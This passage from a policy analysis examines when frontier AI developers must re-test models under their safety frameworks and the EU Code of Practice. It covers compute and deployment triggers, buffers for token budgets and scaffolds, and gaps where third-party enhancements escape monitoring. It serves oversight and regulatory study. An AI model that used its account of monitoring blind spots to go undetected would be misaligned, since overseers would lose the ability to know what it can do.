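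OpenAI's framework of April 2025 relied more on events. It called for a new assessment if a significant change in how the company deployed a model made the existing assessment unsuitable, for example if OpenAI allowed fine-tuning, released the weights or added major features. This trigger is clear for changes that OpenAI makes itself but works less well for changes made by others, since a customer can build a better scaffold without any change in OpenAI's deployment.

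Triggers based on effective compute have a different weakness, which is that they depend on which improvements the company counts. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmarks where they worked best. Nearly every one would exceed a fourfold trigger by itself, but only if the company counted more than training. Companies revise their frameworks often, so anyone who relies on one needs to check the version in force and which kinds of improvement its triggers include. METR (2025) has written a sample framework that follows the EU's Code, with separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

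### How large a safety buffer would have to be

A buffer has to cover the difference between the score a company measures and what people could get from the model before the next test. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens made frontier models' time horizon about seven times as long, which gives a rough idea of the size of that difference in one field.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete eight-hour cyber tasks. If the company tests with 2.5 million tokens, and a budget of 50 million might make the model's time horizon seven times longer, it would need to add safeguards at a measured horizon of about 8 ÷ 7 hours, or 69 minutes. With only a twofold buffer, it would wait until the measured horizon reached four hours, and the model might by then complete 28-hour tasks for someone using 50 million tokens. Testing with 50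 million tokens would remove the need for this part of the buffer, at a cost of about $10 per attempt.

The company would still need a buffer for scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. No good estimate exists of how quickly new scaffolds improve an unchanged model. The published trends, in which horizons double every few months, mostly reflect new models, so applying them to an old one would probably make the buffer too large. A company could produce a better estimate by keeping a few old models and testing them each quarter with the latest public tools. This would be cheap compared with training, and the results would show whether six months is a sensible interval.

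### Who is left uncovered

The table lists the people who might add to the abilities of the model that can break into a server. It assumes that the model has systemic risk under EU law and that its developer has signed the Code.

| Who changes what the model can do | Their own duty to test for dangerous capabilities | The original developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A user who finds a better prompt | None | Monitor the model's use, and reassess if the change is material |
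| A company that adds a command line | Usually none, unless the product is high-risk | Test with similar tools that it knows about |
| A company that fine-tunes the model for less than a third of the original compute | None as a model provider | Check that safeguards are robust against fine-tuning |
| A company that exceeds one third | The full duties of a provider | Continue to assess its own versions |
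| Someone using weights downloaded years ago | None | Possibly none, once the developer has withdrawn the model |

In the first three rows, only the developer has a duty to notice the change, which it may not be able to see. The Code requires it to monitor its model in its own products. It must also describe how other companies' products use the model, but only as far as it knows. Suggested monitoring methods include watching software repositories, public forums and known malware. These could reveal a popular scaffold on GitHub, but not one that a criminal group keeps private.

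The last row is the hardest because the Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the developer stops making the model available. People who have downloaded the weights can keep improving them after that date, but the developer may no longer have a duty to watch for dangerous new versions.

Ordinary law covers part of this gap. Breaking into a server is a crime whichever model the attacker used, and a company that sells a carelessly built agent may be liable for the damage it causes. But these laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and they do not require anyone to find out beforehand what a model has become able to do.

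### The case against wider duties

Requiring everyone who enhances a model to test it would place a disproportionate burden on most of them. A full round of tests under the Code can take 20 business days, so a developer that repeats it every six months can spend about one working month in six on testing. A large company can do that in parallel with other work, but a five-person company that connects a model to a calendar has no biologists or security researchers, and its product is very unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

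Open research would suffer too. Much of what evaluators know about elicitation comes from people who publish prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuned models without asking permission. If they had to assess the danger first, many would publish less, while attackers would ignore the rule. Evaluators might then have worse methods than attackers.

Vague triggers are hard to enforce. If the law required a new test after any "material" improvement, a cautious company would test after every update, while a careless one would never test. To punish the careless company, a regulator would have to prove that it should have noticed a material improvement. Fixed triggers, such as a tenfold increase in the token budget, are easier to enforce but easier to avoid, since a company could raise the budget ninefold without having to test again.

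These are good arguments against making everyone run tests, but weaker ones against a duty to pass on information. A company that learns its coding agent can break into protected networks could email the model's developer, which already has the staff to investigate. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. The Code also requires developers to make it easier for these companies and for users to report serious incidents. Neither measure requires anyone to report a dangerous capability before it has caused harm.

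People can avoid a reporting duty by not looking for anything to report. The Code partly compensates by requiring developers to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, such access may be the most practical way for outsiders to discover that it can do more than it could at release.
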